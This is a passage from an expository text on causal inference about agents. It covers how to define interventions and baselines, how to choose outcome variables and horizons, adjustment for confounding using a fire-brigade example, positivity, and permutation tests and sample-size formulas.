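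Both results follow from the definition of empowerment, so they are checks on a method and not discoveries about agents. An analysis that gives a positive score to a system with only one operation must contain an error. The timetable mistake is harder to detect because the arithmetic is correct, and changing the timetable really would change the world. The investigator has to check separately whether the agent can set the timetable.

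### When an action counts as an intervention

Whatever an investigator does to force an operation may also affect the outcome in another way. Suppose somebody has cut the wire between the switch and the lamp, but a motion sensor on a separate circuit lights the same lamp whenever a person enters the room. An assistant walks in to turn the switch on, and stays outside to leave it off. If the bulb is reliable, the lamp lights in every "on" trial and in no "off" trial. The assistant's entrance explains the whole difference, even though the switch appears to work.

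Having the assistant enter the room in both kinds of trial would remove the false difference. But the sensor would then light the lamp every time, which would hide the switch's effect if the wire were intact. Operating the switch by remote control avoids both problems.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, discuss a harder case, in which someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. If the participants in a study also take up vigorous exercise, the study measures the combined effect and may find no harm because the exercise offsets the smoking. But the participants cannot keep everything else the same. Smokers take breaks and carry lighters, and the study should not hold their heart health fixed, because that is the outcome.

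The natural solution is to require an action to change only its target. In Jørgensen and colleagues' formal version, an action counts as an intervention on X in a given model if it meets three conditions:

- It gives X the distribution that the intervention prescribes.
- It leaves unchanged how every other variable depends on its direct causes.
- It creates no dependencies that the model rules out.

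Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts, so the rule is circular. If an experiment contradicts the model, a defender can always reply that the experimenter must have changed something else too, so the action was not the intervention in question. Any model that fits the observational distribution passes the test, even if its arrows point the wrong way.

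They also show that the problem is hard to avoid, because any rule with four attractive properties is equivalent to the circular one. Under such a rule, an action that produces an intervention's predicted distribution counts as that intervention, and no action counts as two interventions with different predictions. The verdict doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration, and an action that creates new dependencies doesn't count as an intervention.

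One way to avoid the circularity is to count an action as an intervention on X whenever it changes X as prescribed, even if it changes other things too. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their model, raising total cholesterol by one unit raises a heart disease score by 2 on average if the extra unit is LDL, but lowers it by 1 if the extra unit is HDL. A model that contains only total cholesterol and fits the observational data predicts a rise of 0.5. Either action refutes this model under the more permissive rule, but neither does under the circular rule, because each action then also counts as an intervention on heart disease.

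The permissive rule can also reject a sound model because of an action that interferes with several variables. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider counting only the simplest action that sets X as prescribed, but the result depends on how simplicity is measured. In their example, a figure can move to any of six positions in a row and earns a reward at the odd-numbered ones. A model that records only "left" or "right" predicts a reward for two thirds of moves to the left. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left-hand positions at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which always ends at position 2 and earns no reward.

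These difficulties are less serious when the question is whether an agent's operations make a difference. They arise from treating an action as an intervention on some further variable, such as cholesterol, whereas here the operation itself is the variable to set. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a box with knobs and meters, and consider treating the knobs as the only things anyone can set. They object that this gives up on understanding the causal relations inside the box. But causal relevance depends only on what turning the knobs does. If an agent's smoking always comes with exercise, the comparison correctly gives the effect of doing both, though not of smoking alone.

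The same approach works when operations constrain one another. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can change only one. An investigator can treat each complete schedule as one operation. The investigator still has to make sure that an operation has the same effects when it is forced as when the agent performs it, which the assistant in the lamp example failed to do.

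### The baseline

An investigator can test whether an agent's operations are causally relevant at all by comparing each one with a single baseline, which can be any feasible operation. If every operation gives the same outcome distribution as the baseline, they all give the same distribution as one another. With 100 operations, 99 comparisons are therefore enough to determine whether any of the 4,950 pairs differ.

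The choice of baseline does matter when the question is what one particular operation changes. Suppose a plant survives a dry week with probability 0.1 if the gardener leaves it alone, 0.9 if the gardener waters it and 0.5 if the gardener floods it. The gardener usually waters it. The effect of flooding then depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Probability of survival under the baseline | Change if the gardener floods the plant |
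|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| The usual behaviour, watering | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| One of the three operations at random | 0.5 | 0 |

Doing nothing is a natural baseline for judging what difference an agent makes, but it isn't always clear what doing nothing means. For someone leaning on a door to keep it shut, it could mean continuing to lean or letting go. This baseline also makes neglect look harmless, because a gardener who neglects a plant is already doing nothing. Woodward notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on an interventionist account, failing to water a plant can cause its death, since watering would have changed the outcome. Theories that require a continuous physical process between cause and effect deny this.

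Usual behaviour is a better baseline for measuring the effect of a departure from routine, such as a week when the gardener forgets to water. However, usual behaviour is often a policy that responds to circumstances, not a single operation. As in the earlier coin example, forced operations can all produce the same outcome distribution even when it differs from the policy's, so this baseline cannot show whether the operations themselves are relevant.

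Choosing the baseline operation at random favours none of the alternatives, but the result depends on how the investigator counts them. If watering with a can and watering with a hose count as separate operations, the probability of survival under a random choice rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Flooding then appears to lower it by 0.1, although nothing about the plant has changed. An investigator who reports the effect of a single operation should therefore name the baseline.

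### The circularity objection

Menzies and Price propose that a cause is an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect. If they are right, defining agency in terms of causal difference is circular, because causation is itself defined in terms of agency.

Menzies and Price wanted to explain causation without relying on any causal notion. They argued that people know from early childhood, by direct experience, what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another, so they can understand "bringing about" before they have a concept of cause. Van Aken (2018) explains in *Causal Interactionism* that they thought causation depends on human agency much as colour depends on human vision.

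The theory has difficulty with causes nobody can manipulate. Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no one can move the plates. Menzies and Price reply that the earthquake resembles, in its intrinsic features, situations people can manipulate, such as seismologists' artificial models. Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full scale. A model resembles the earthquake in the right way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation that the theory was supposed to explain. This is a strong objection to the claim that agency is more basic than causation.

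Janzing and Garrido Mejia also start from actions, but they don't require a free agent. They define the direction of causation using a set of *elementary actions* on a system. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes that relation. In one example, players can swap a red ball in an urn for a blue one or vice versa, and can add or remove red balls. Swapping changes the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing red balls changes the total but not the number of blue balls. The number of blue balls therefore counts as a cause of the number of red balls. If players could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would be reversed.

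On this view, what causes what can depend on which actions are available, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this may be worrying. This dependence need not make a definition of agency circular, because the elementary actions are physical changes to a system, and coin tosses can determine which of them occur. The definition would be circular only if "action" already meant something that only an agent can do.

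Woodward answers that an intervention needs no agent, so defining agency through interventions doesn't presuppose agency. A different circularity remains, because an intervention must itself cause a change in its target. Woodward argues that this circularity is harmless. One can check Woodward's conditions for an intervention on X without already knowing whether X affects Y, which is why experiments can teach people something new. Woodward finds Pearl's version more problematic, since it requires an intervention to leave intact any mechanism that connects X to Y. Jørgensen and colleagues make a circularity of this kind precise in their proof.

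Woodward's answer does not explain causation in non-causal terms. That is a drawback for a theory of causation, but a definition of agency can assume that causation is already understood.

Price later argued that the agency theory is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, though he accepted that the agency theory lacks some elements Woodward rightly stresses. Van Aken argues that both philosophers treat causation as objective only in a relative sense, and that Woodward's theory still relies on mental agency, such as deliberate reasoning. Even if Van Aken is right, the investigator does the reasoning, not the system under test. An investigator can therefore find that a thermostat's operations change a room's temperature without first assuming that the thermostat is an agent. But if Van Aken is right, the definition could not give an account of agency that presupposes no agents.

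## Choosing which future states to compare, and how far ahead

Almost every agent's operations would count as causally relevant if the outcome variable included the position of every molecule outside the agent's boundary, since any movement displaces some air. That result would be true but useless, because a prisoner who rattles a locked door disturbs the air as much as a guard who unlocks it, but only the guard changes whether the door is open. An investigator therefore has to choose an outcome variable and a horizon that suit the question.

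### Coarse and fine outcome variables

Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, define causal effects on events, such as an image's containing a cat, because single pixels rarely mean enough to support an interesting causal question. One of their examples concerns a traveller whom somebody forces to buy travel insurance or to go without it. The insured traveller tends to choose a more dangerous trip:

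| Danger of the trip | Probability if forced to buy insurance | Probability if forced to go without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When all three danger levels are recorded, the largest difference for any event is 0.25, for a trip without danger. Recording only whether the danger is high gives a difference of 0.20, and recording only whether it is low gives 0.05.

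Merging outcomes into coarser classes can hide a difference between two operations but cannot create one. A class's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, so if each member has the same probability under both operations, the class does too. If the members' probabilities differ between the operations, the differences can cancel in the sum.

An agent's choice of operation can change how two variables are related without changing the distribution of either one. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives an example that can be restated with two lamps. A fair coin decides whether the first lamp is lit. Under one operation the second lamp matches the first, and under the other it does the opposite. Each lamp is lit half the time under either operation, so recording the lamps separately cannot distinguish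 the operations. Recording them together can, because the lamps always match under the first operation and never match under the second.

The same limit applies to noisy measurement. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) describes the general principle, called the *data processing inequality*. Passing two distributions through the same random process cannot increase the difference between them, for a broad family of difference measures. If the blur is the same under both operations, a blurred photograph of the lamps can therefore hide an effect but cannot create a false one. These results apply to the true probabilities, not to estimates from a small sample, where using a few broad classes may reveal a real difference that would remain uncertain with many sparse classes.

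In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) look for the coarsest outcome variable that keeps all the causal information. They put two outcomes in the same class if they are equally likely under every manipulation. In their simulation, 100 neurons respond to images. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other neurons fall into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image shows. Sorting the recordings by appearance would split the real classes by this irrelevant rhythm. The algorithm instead sorts them by their probabilities under each image and recovers the four classes that matter: pulse, rhythm, both and neither.

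Two future states can be merged without losing information about which operation the agent performed if the ratio of their probabilities is the same under every operation. Chalupka and colleagues' claim that any grouping coarser than theirs loses information is therefore slightly too strong. For example, if a lit lamp shows green twice as often as red under every operation, their rule keeps green and red apart because the two are not equally likely, but merging them into "lit" loses nothing about the operation. A more practical difficulty is that the grouping depends on the distributions the test is meant to find. An investigator can learn the grouping from a pilot experiment, but then has to test it on new data.

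Some research finds more causal power in coarser descriptions, which appears to contradict the merging rule. *A Law of Emergence* (2025), for instance, finds the most causal power at an intermediate scale. But this paper and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) redefine the intervention at each scale, setting the coarse variable and spreading probability as evenly as possible over the fine states that belong to each of its values.

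Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three at random, while state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter chooses the starting state uniformly, the next state carries 0.81 bits of information about it. If the experimenter merges the first three states and chooses uniformly between the two that remain, the figure rises to 1 bit. The whole increase comes from choosing state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time, since the merged description also gives 0.81 bits if state 4 is still chosen a quarter of the time. The merging rule holds when the operations, and how often the experimenter chooses each, stay the same.

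### How an effect fades

Suppose an agent can open or shut a door at the start, and in each minute after that, passers-by change its state with probability 0.1. After one minute, the door is open with probability 0.9 if the agent opened it and 0.1 if the agent shut it, so the difference between the two probabilities has fallen from 1 to 0.8. Each further minute multiplies the difference by 0.8 again. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) gives the general factor for a two-state system that switches with probability δ, which is |1 − 2δ|.

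| Minutes | P(open) after do(open) | P(open) after do(shut) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |

The difference never reaches zero, so by the strict definition the agent's operations remain relevant to the door at every horizon. But the difference becomes harder to detect as the horizon grows. A conventional test with an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 340 trials of each operation at ten minutes and about 30,000 at twenty.

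An irreversible action can keep its full effect over time. If an agent can either shred the only copy of a document or lock it in a perfectly secure safe, the difference in the probability that the document exists stays at 1. But the effect shrinks if the result of the alternative doesn't last. If a document in the safe has a 10% chance of being lost each year, the difference falls to about 0.35 after ten years, even though nobody can restore the shredded copy.

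### When the difference can grow

If the outcome variable is the full state, and the world evolves by the same rule after either operation, the difference cannot grow. Pleasance (2026), in *Lecture notes on classical and quantum non-Markovianity*, gives a short proof for the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. Let d_j be the difference between the two probabilities of state j, and V_ij the probability of moving from j to i in the next step. The new difference for state i is then the sum of V_ij d_j over all j. Positive and negative terms can cancel in that sum, and the V_ij for each j add up to 1, so

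½ Σ_i |Σ_j V_ij d_j| ≤ ½ Σ_j |d_j|

The left side is the distance after the step, and the right side is the distance before it. So if two operations give the same distribution over the full state at one time, they give the same distribution at every later time.

The full state has to include everything that carries a trace of the operation into the future, even if it lies inside the agent. If an agent secretly makes a decision today and acts on it tomorrow, the difference in the outside world stays at 0 until the agent acts. It can grow after that because the agent's memory preserved the decision.

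Investigators usually track only part of the state, so delayed effects are common. Suppose an agent either posts a letter or keeps it, and the letter takes three days to arrive. If the outcome variable is whether the letter is on the recipient's doormat, the difference is 0 for two days and becomes 1 on the third. The full state differs all along because it includes the letter in the postal system.

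*Signatures of non-Markovianity in classical single-time probability distributions* (Smirne, Stabile and Vacchini, 2012) interprets a rise in the distance between two distributions as the recovery of information that had become unobservable. The paper studies a system that jumps between two sites after random waits. If each jump has a single stage, with a constant chance of completion at every moment, the distance between the distributions from the two starting sites only falls. If each jump requires two such stages that the observer cannot see, the distance partly recovers, by 0.045 in total. Beyond three hidden stages, the total recovery grows roughly linearly with their number. *Relative Entropy Revivals Caused by Memory-Induced Loss of Divisibility* (2026) finds similar temporary rises in other small systems with memory, using a different measure of distance.

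Pleasance notes that such a recovery can never raise the distance above its initial value. That limit applies when the two cases initially differ only in the part under observation. Posting a letter changes the hidden part, so the difference on the doormat can start at 0 and reach 1. Finding no effect at one horizon therefore doesn't rule out an effect at a later one, unless the outcome variable is the full state.

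### A chaotic system

Chaos seems to be an exception, because tiny changes grow. The map x → 2x mod 1 doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Suppose an agent can leave the starting point at 0.2 or shift it to 0.200001. The gap doubles at every step, reaching about 0.001 after ten steps and 0.13 after seventeen. Soon afterwards the two trajectories look unrelated.

The total variation distance, however, doesn't grow. It ignores how far apart two states are, so with a known starting point it is 1 from the outset and stays there. But if the investigator uses a coarse outcome variable, recording only whether the number is above or below one half, the two operations give the same answer for sixteen steps and different answers at the seventeenth.

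Now suppose the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Shifting it by a millionth, with values past 1 continuing from 0, leaves the distribution uniform. Doubling also leaves it uniform, because the numbers that land in any interval come from two intervals half as long. Shifting and not shifting therefore give identical distributions at every horizon, so the operations are causally irrelevant in this context, even though the shift changes every individual trajectory. Whether a tiny push is relevant to a chaotic system thus depends on how precisely the context specifies the system's state.

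### Two studies that fixed these choices

In the ring world that Tsiokos built, the horizon determined whether a change to the rules appeared to matter. In one version, the distance covered by a move to the left or right depends on a phase that alternates from step to step. In the other version the phase has no effect on moves. Tsiokos calculated the agent's median empowerment, with its position on the ring as the outcome variable:

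| Steps | Empowerment if the phase matters (bits) | Empowerment if it does not (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.661 | 1.122 |
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.103 |
| 4 | 1.689 | 1.086 |
| 5 | 1.663 | 1.072 |

An investigator who looked only one step ahead would conclude that the phase made no difference to the agent's control. From two steps on, the agent can exploit the order of its moves. From one starting state, "right, then left" and "left, then right" lead to distributions with a total variation distance of 0.672 if the phase matters and 0.096 if it doesn't. Tsiokos describes the distributions in the second case as coinciding, although they differ slightly.

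These gains don't conflict with Pleasance's proof, because a longer horizon in Tsiokos's calculation gives the agent more moves, while the proof concerns what happens after an operation is over. The outcome variable also limits the result. An observer who recorded only which half of the ring the agent was in could never find more than 1 bit, because a variable with two values cannot carry more.

LuValle and colleagues include the boundary, the scale of observation and the horizon in an experiment's specification. They study *cellular automata*, rows of on-or-off cells that update together by fixed rules. In their main experiment, ten cells in a ring of 210 represent the agent and follow one rule, while the other 200 follow another. After 64 updates they flip one cell, and for the next 32 updates they compare the result with an identical run without the flip. They average only over cells that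 the change could have reached, since influence travels at most one cell per update. To measure whether the agent's own cells retain the change, they use only updates 17 to 32 after the flip.

They applied this design to 2,000 pairs of rules and tested horizons of 16, 32 and 64 updates in separate sensitivity runs. They did not preregister the study. The timing of the flips also mattered. For one pair of rules, a score that combines retention with influence in both directions fell from 0.044 for flips at the start to 0.015 for flips after 512 updates. Where they detected no response, they concluded only that the chosen flips produced none within the chosen horizon.

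### Stating the choices in advance

An investigator should write down the outcome variable and the horizon before looking at any results. The outcome variable should be the feature the question is about, defined by its categories and by where and how it is measured. "The room gets warmer" is too vague, but "the thermometer on the north wall reads at least 18 degrees" is precise enough. If the effect might appear only in a combination of features, as with the two lamps, the plan should include recording those features together.

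The investigator should choose the horizon based on what is known about the mechanism. It should be long enough for the operation to affect the outcome by the slowest plausible route, and short enough that the effect has not faded. For a letter, a week is reasonable but an hour is too short. If the delay is uncertain, the investigator can observe at several times or record whether the event happens before a deadline. A short window can also make a system that cycles look irregular. One of LuValle and colleagues' automata typically settled into a cycle after about 45 updates, but the cycle was 256 updates long.

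Trying many outcome variables and horizons makes a false positive likely. With twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one is 64%. The plan should name one main comparison or correct for the number of comparisons, as LuValle and colleagues did for six of theirs. A variable that looks promising only after the data are in should be tested in a new experiment. If the investigator finds nothing, the report should give the limits of the search, such as "no detectable difference in the temperature at the north wall within two hours", rather than just "no effect".

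## Obtaining the interventional distributions

Suppose a fire brigade can send many engines or few to a burning house, and the outcome variable is whether the fire destroys the house. Half of all fires are severe. The brigade judges severity from the emergency call, and it sends many engines to 90% of severe fires and 10% of mild ones. The probability of losing the house is as follows:

| | Many engines | Few engines |
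|---|---|---|
| Severe fire | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mild fire | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Extra engines help at both kinds of fire, but the brigade's records seem to show the opposite. Out of 1,000 fires, 500 get many engines. Of these, 450 are severe and 50 are mild, so the brigade can expect to lose 270 + 5 = 275 houses. The other 500 fires include only 50 severe ones, and the brigade loses 40 + 90 = 130 houses. Hence

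P(lost | many) = 0.55 and P(lost | few) = 0.26

Fire engines look harmful because the brigade sends more of them to fires that are already more dangerous. To find their actual effect, an investigator can randomise the number of engines, adjust the records for severity, or compute the result from a model of how fires respond to engines.

### Randomising the operation

If a coin toss decides how many engines go to each fire, about half of the fires in each group will be severe. The expected losses are then

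P(lost | do(many)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

P(lost | do(few)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

so extra engines save 15 houses in every hundred. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, prove that randomisation gives the interventional distribution. The coin replaces the operation's usual causes, just as do(a) does, so P(w | a) and P(w | do(a)) are equal in the trial. The coin also balances causes that nobody has recorded or even thought of, which is the main advantage of an experiment.

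When the number of engines is chosen at random, the probability of sending few can differ from 50% and can vary from fire to fire. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti, 2006) includes interventions that choose the action at random with probabilities that depend on the circumstances. A brigade reluctant to send few engines to severe fires could do so only 20% of the time, as long as the investigator compares outcomes separately for severe and mild fires.

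Randomisation assumes that the assignment affects the house only through the engines and that the crews follow it. If commanders ignore the coin toss at the worst fires, comparing fires by the number of engines that actually arrived is again confounded by the severity of the fire. Comparing them by the result of the coin toss keeps the groups similar, but it measures the effect of the assignment rather than the effect of the engines themselves.

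The outcome of one case must also not depend on what the agent does in another. Wang and colleagues give vaccination as an example where this fails, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated. It could also fail for the brigade, since engines at one fire are unavailable for the next. A trial that randomises a few fires might therefore show the benefit of extra engines but miss the shortage that always sending them would cause. To measure the effect of that shortage, the brigade would have to randomise its policy for whole days or districts.

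### Adjusting for common causes

When an experiment is impossible, the investigator can sometimes calculate the same distributions from the records. If S stands for the common causes of the operation and the outcome, the *adjustment formula* is

P(w | do(a)) = Σ P(w | a, s) P(s)

where the sum runs over the values of S. Pearl and colleagues derive it from two facts about the intervention. Forcing the number of engines doesn't change how many fires are severe, and it doesn't change how a fire of given severity responds to a given number of engines. One can therefore take the loss rates within each level of severity from the records and average them in the proportions in which fires occur. For the brigade this gives 0.35 and 0.50, as in the trial. The misleading figures of 0.55 and 0.26 come from averaging the same loss rates with P(s | a) in place of P(s), so that severe fires count for 90%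 of one group and 10% of the other.

According to Wang and colleagues, epidemiologists knew this method as "direct standardization" as early as 1844. An equivalent method weights each recorded case by 1/P(a | s), so that cases count for more when the action was rare in that state. The 270 houses lost in severe fires with many engines then count as 270/0.9 = 300, and the 5 lost in mild fires count as 5/0.1 = 50. The total is 350 per 1,000 fires, which is again 0.35.

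We can also use the same records to predict the results of a policy. If the brigade sent many engines to every severe fire and few to every mild one, it would lose 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of houses. It now loses 40.5%, and would lose 35% if it always sent many engines.

The formula holds under three conditions:

- Within each level of S, nothing else makes the operation and the outcome vary together.
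- An operation has the same consequences when someone forces it as when the agent chooses it.
- Every operation being compared sometimes occurs at every level of S.

To check the first condition, Pearl and colleagues draw the causes as arrows and apply the *backdoor criterion*. S must block every path between the operation and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the operation, and it must contain no effect of the operation. The operation's direct causes always meet this criterion. If the dispatcher decides based only on the caller's report, the investigator can adjust for the report even if nobody recorded the true severity. This is useful for studying agents because it may be easier to record everything an agent's choice depends on than everything that affects the world.

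Adjusting for the wrong variable can create an error. Extra engines save houses partly by stopping the fire from spreading, so comparing only fires that had spread equally far an hour later would hide much of the benefit. Selecting cases by a common effect of the operation and the outcome can also create an error. Suppose a newspaper reports a fire only if many engines turn up or the house is destroyed. Then every reported fire with few engines is one that destroyed the house, which makes extra engines look far better than they are.

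Records usually cannot show whether a common cause is missing. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, describes two worlds that produce identical records. In both, an agent sees a coin that the records leave out, and performs operation 1 on heads and operation 0 on tails. In the first world the operation determines the outcome, while in the second the coin does, with heads giving 1 and tails giving 0. The outcome therefore always matches the operation in both sets of records. But forcing operation 1 produces outcome 1 every time in the first world and only half the time in the second.

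An interventional distribution can sometimes be calculated despite a hidden common cause. Pearl and colleagues invent data in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers have lung cancer, while an unrecorded genotype may influence both smoking and cancer. They assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, and that the genotype does not affect tar directly. One can then calculate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer separately, and combine them. The resulting cancer rate is 54.75% if everyone is made to smoke and 50.25% if no one is allowed to. The method needs an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect, which is a demanding requirement.

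### Computing the distributions from a model

An investigator who knows the mechanisms can calculate the distributions without observing the agent, by fixing the operation in a structural causal model and running the model many times. Tsiokos could do this for the artificial ring world because its rules were completely known. For real systems, extra simulated runs reduce random error but cannot correct a mistake in the model.

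The main assumption, which Wang and colleagues call *autonomy*, is that every other mechanism keeps working the same way when the operation is forced. They note that it can fail in medicine, where giving a treatment may change the patient's behaviour or how people report the outcome. A model learned from records can also reproduce the bias in those records. A program trained to predict losses from the number of engines alone would learn 0.55 and 0.26. These forecasts are accurate as long as the brigade keeps its present habits, but they are wrong about what would happen if it changed them.

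If the model's distribution for each operation is within a total variation distance ε of the truth, a predicted distance greater than 2ε means the true distributions differ. However, small errors can add up over many steps. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly assigns a small probability at each step to the system getting permanently stuck. If that probability is 0.01, the model's forecast is off by 0.18 after 20 steps.

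Zhu and colleagues study agents that plan with a learned *world model*, a program that predicts the consequences of actions. They propose that an agent should follow the model's suggestion only if the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the model's relevant error. In a simulation with 11,520 decisions, this rule reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

### Operations the agent never performs

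Suppose the brigade now sends many engines to every severe fire and few to every mild one. It loses 60% of houses in severe fires and 20% in mild ones. Its records contain no severe fires with few engines and no mild fires with many, so they lack two of the four loss rates in the adjustment formula, and recording more fires under the same policy would not supply them.

The missing rates could be anything from 0 to 1, so the investigator can conclude only that P(lost | do(many)) is between 0.30 and 0.80 and P(lost | do(few)) is between 0.10 and 0.60. Assuming that extra engines never make things worse narrows the first range to 0.30 to 0.40 and the second to 0.40 to 0.60. Both probabilities could still be 0.40, in which case the extra engines make no difference.

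Statisticians call the missing condition *positivity*: P(a | s) must be above zero for every operation and every situation in the comparison. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) points out that adjusting for more variables can remove bias but make positivity harder to satisfy. If an agent follows a fixed rule, positivity fails once the investigator has recorded everything the rule depends on, because the agent then performs only one operation in each situation and the investigator has no other operation to compare it with.

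The problem is common in software. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) says positivity is the main practical constraint on judging, from records alone, whether a different step by a programming agent would have prevented a failure. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) warns that the same problem can arise with algorithms that learn which option is best while they operate. Some, such as those that always choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate, give every other option zero probability each time they choose.

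Yu applies the conditions for adjustment to *world-action models*, which control robots by predicting what will happen next and then inferring which action goes with that future. Engineers train them on recorded demonstrations. If the model has learned the demonstrations perfectly and the three conditions hold, the effect of an action in situation h is

P(w | do(a), h) = P(w | h) P(a | w, h) / P(a | h)

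The first factor is the model's forecast, and the second is its inference from the future to the action. If the demonstrator never takes action a in situation h, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Even when the formula is defined, using the model in the standard way only reproduces the demonstrator's choices and doesn't compare actions.

Yu also shows how much a learner can lose through this ignorance. In two possible worlds, a demonstrator always performs a familiar action that yields ½. An untried action yields 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner that sees only the demonstrations must behave the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it gets, on average, at least ¼ less than it could have. A learner that copies the demonstrator gets ½ less than it could have in the world where the untried action yields 1. One trial of the untried action reveals which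 world the learner is in, but only because the payoffs are certain.

Zhu and colleagues prove a related theorem about blame. In their example, an agent considers two actions, and its world model predicts that both will fail. The agent breaks the tie by choosing the first, which always fails. With a correct world model, it would have chosen the second, which succeeds with probability p. A third action always succeeds, but the agent never considers it. The loss is mostly due to the faulty world model if p is close to 1, and to the agent's narrow search if p is close to 0.

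Because the agent never tries the second action, its record is the same for every value of p. So no method of dividing the blame can guarantee an error smaller than half the total loss, however long the record is. Checking the world model's forecasts against the record would not expose the fault either, because the model is correct about the action the agent does perform. Repeated trials of the second action would reveal p. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of worlds that shared the same record but differed in the effect of one untried action. Targeted trials raised the accuracy of the attributions from 50.25%, about chance, to 100%.

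Both theorems concern what records alone can establish in the worst case. An investigator with independent knowledge of the mechanism can often establish more. For example, someone who knows how fire spreads can predict, without testing it, that a severe fire left unattended would probably destroy the house.

### Deciding whether two samples differ

Even a perfect experiment yields only samples from the interventional distributions, and two samples from the same distribution rarely match exactly. If two people each toss a fair coin ten times, their proportions of heads will differ by 0.18 on average. Because a distance cannot be negative, these chance differences do not cancel out, and estimates of distance tend to be too high.

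The size of this bias depends on the number of possible outcomes. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an outcome is. According to a classical result reported in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), calculating it from observed frequencies gives a value that is too low by about (r − 1)/(2n) nats, where r is the number of possible outcomes, n is the number of cases and a nat is 1.44 bits. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a common measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the entropy of the two groups combined minus the average of their separate entropies. The combined group has twice as many cases, so its entropy has only half the bias. If the operations have the same effect and each has n cases, the estimated divergence is therefore too high by about

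(r − 1)/(4n) nats

With 20 possible outcomes and 100 cases of each operation, this is 0.07 bits. The true divergence between loss rates of 0.35 and 0.50 is only 0.017 bits, so an estimate several times as large could easily arise by chance.

A *permutation test* handles this problem for any measure of distance. The investigator calculates the distance between the two groups, then repeatedly shuffles the labels for which operation each case received, recalculating the distance each time. If the operation makes no difference, the real labels are one more random arrangement. The *p-value* is the proportion of arrangements that give a distance at least as large as the real one. Investigators conventionally conclude that there is an effect if the p-value is below 5%. The shuffled data have the same upward bias as the real data, so the bias does not produce false positives.

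For example, suppose coin flips assign many engines to four of eight fires and few to the other four. The brigade loses all four houses with few engines and saves the rest. There are 70 ways to divide eight fires into two labelled groups of four, and only two of them completely separate the lost houses from the saved ones, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

The shuffling must match the way the operation was assigned. In the brigade's original records, shuffling all the labels together would detect the misleading difference between 0.55 and 0.26. Shuffling only among fires of equal severity tests the effect of the engines, provided that severity is the only common cause.

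The investigator should also decide in advance how many cases to collect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases for each operation. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 to 80% *power*, the probability of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists. For 0.35 and 0.50, the formula gives 167 fires with each response. A slightly different approximation in *Statistical primer* gives 170. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, so telling 0.425 from 0.50 takes about 690 fires with each response.

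The required sample size depends on the design. Comparing fires of equal severity within the trial removes some of the random variation and reduces the requirement from 167 to about 114. Adjusting the brigade's original records takes about 515 fires in total, compared with 334 for the simple trial, because the estimate relies heavily on the few fires where the brigade departed from its habit.

Cases that resemble one another carry less information than independent ones. When the investigator assigns cases in groups of m, Naqvi and colleagues multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures the similarity within a group. If each coin toss decided the response to 20 consecutive fires and ρ were 0.05, the trial would need 326 fires with each response instead of 167. A permutation test would then have to shuffle the labels of whole groups.

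### When no difference appears

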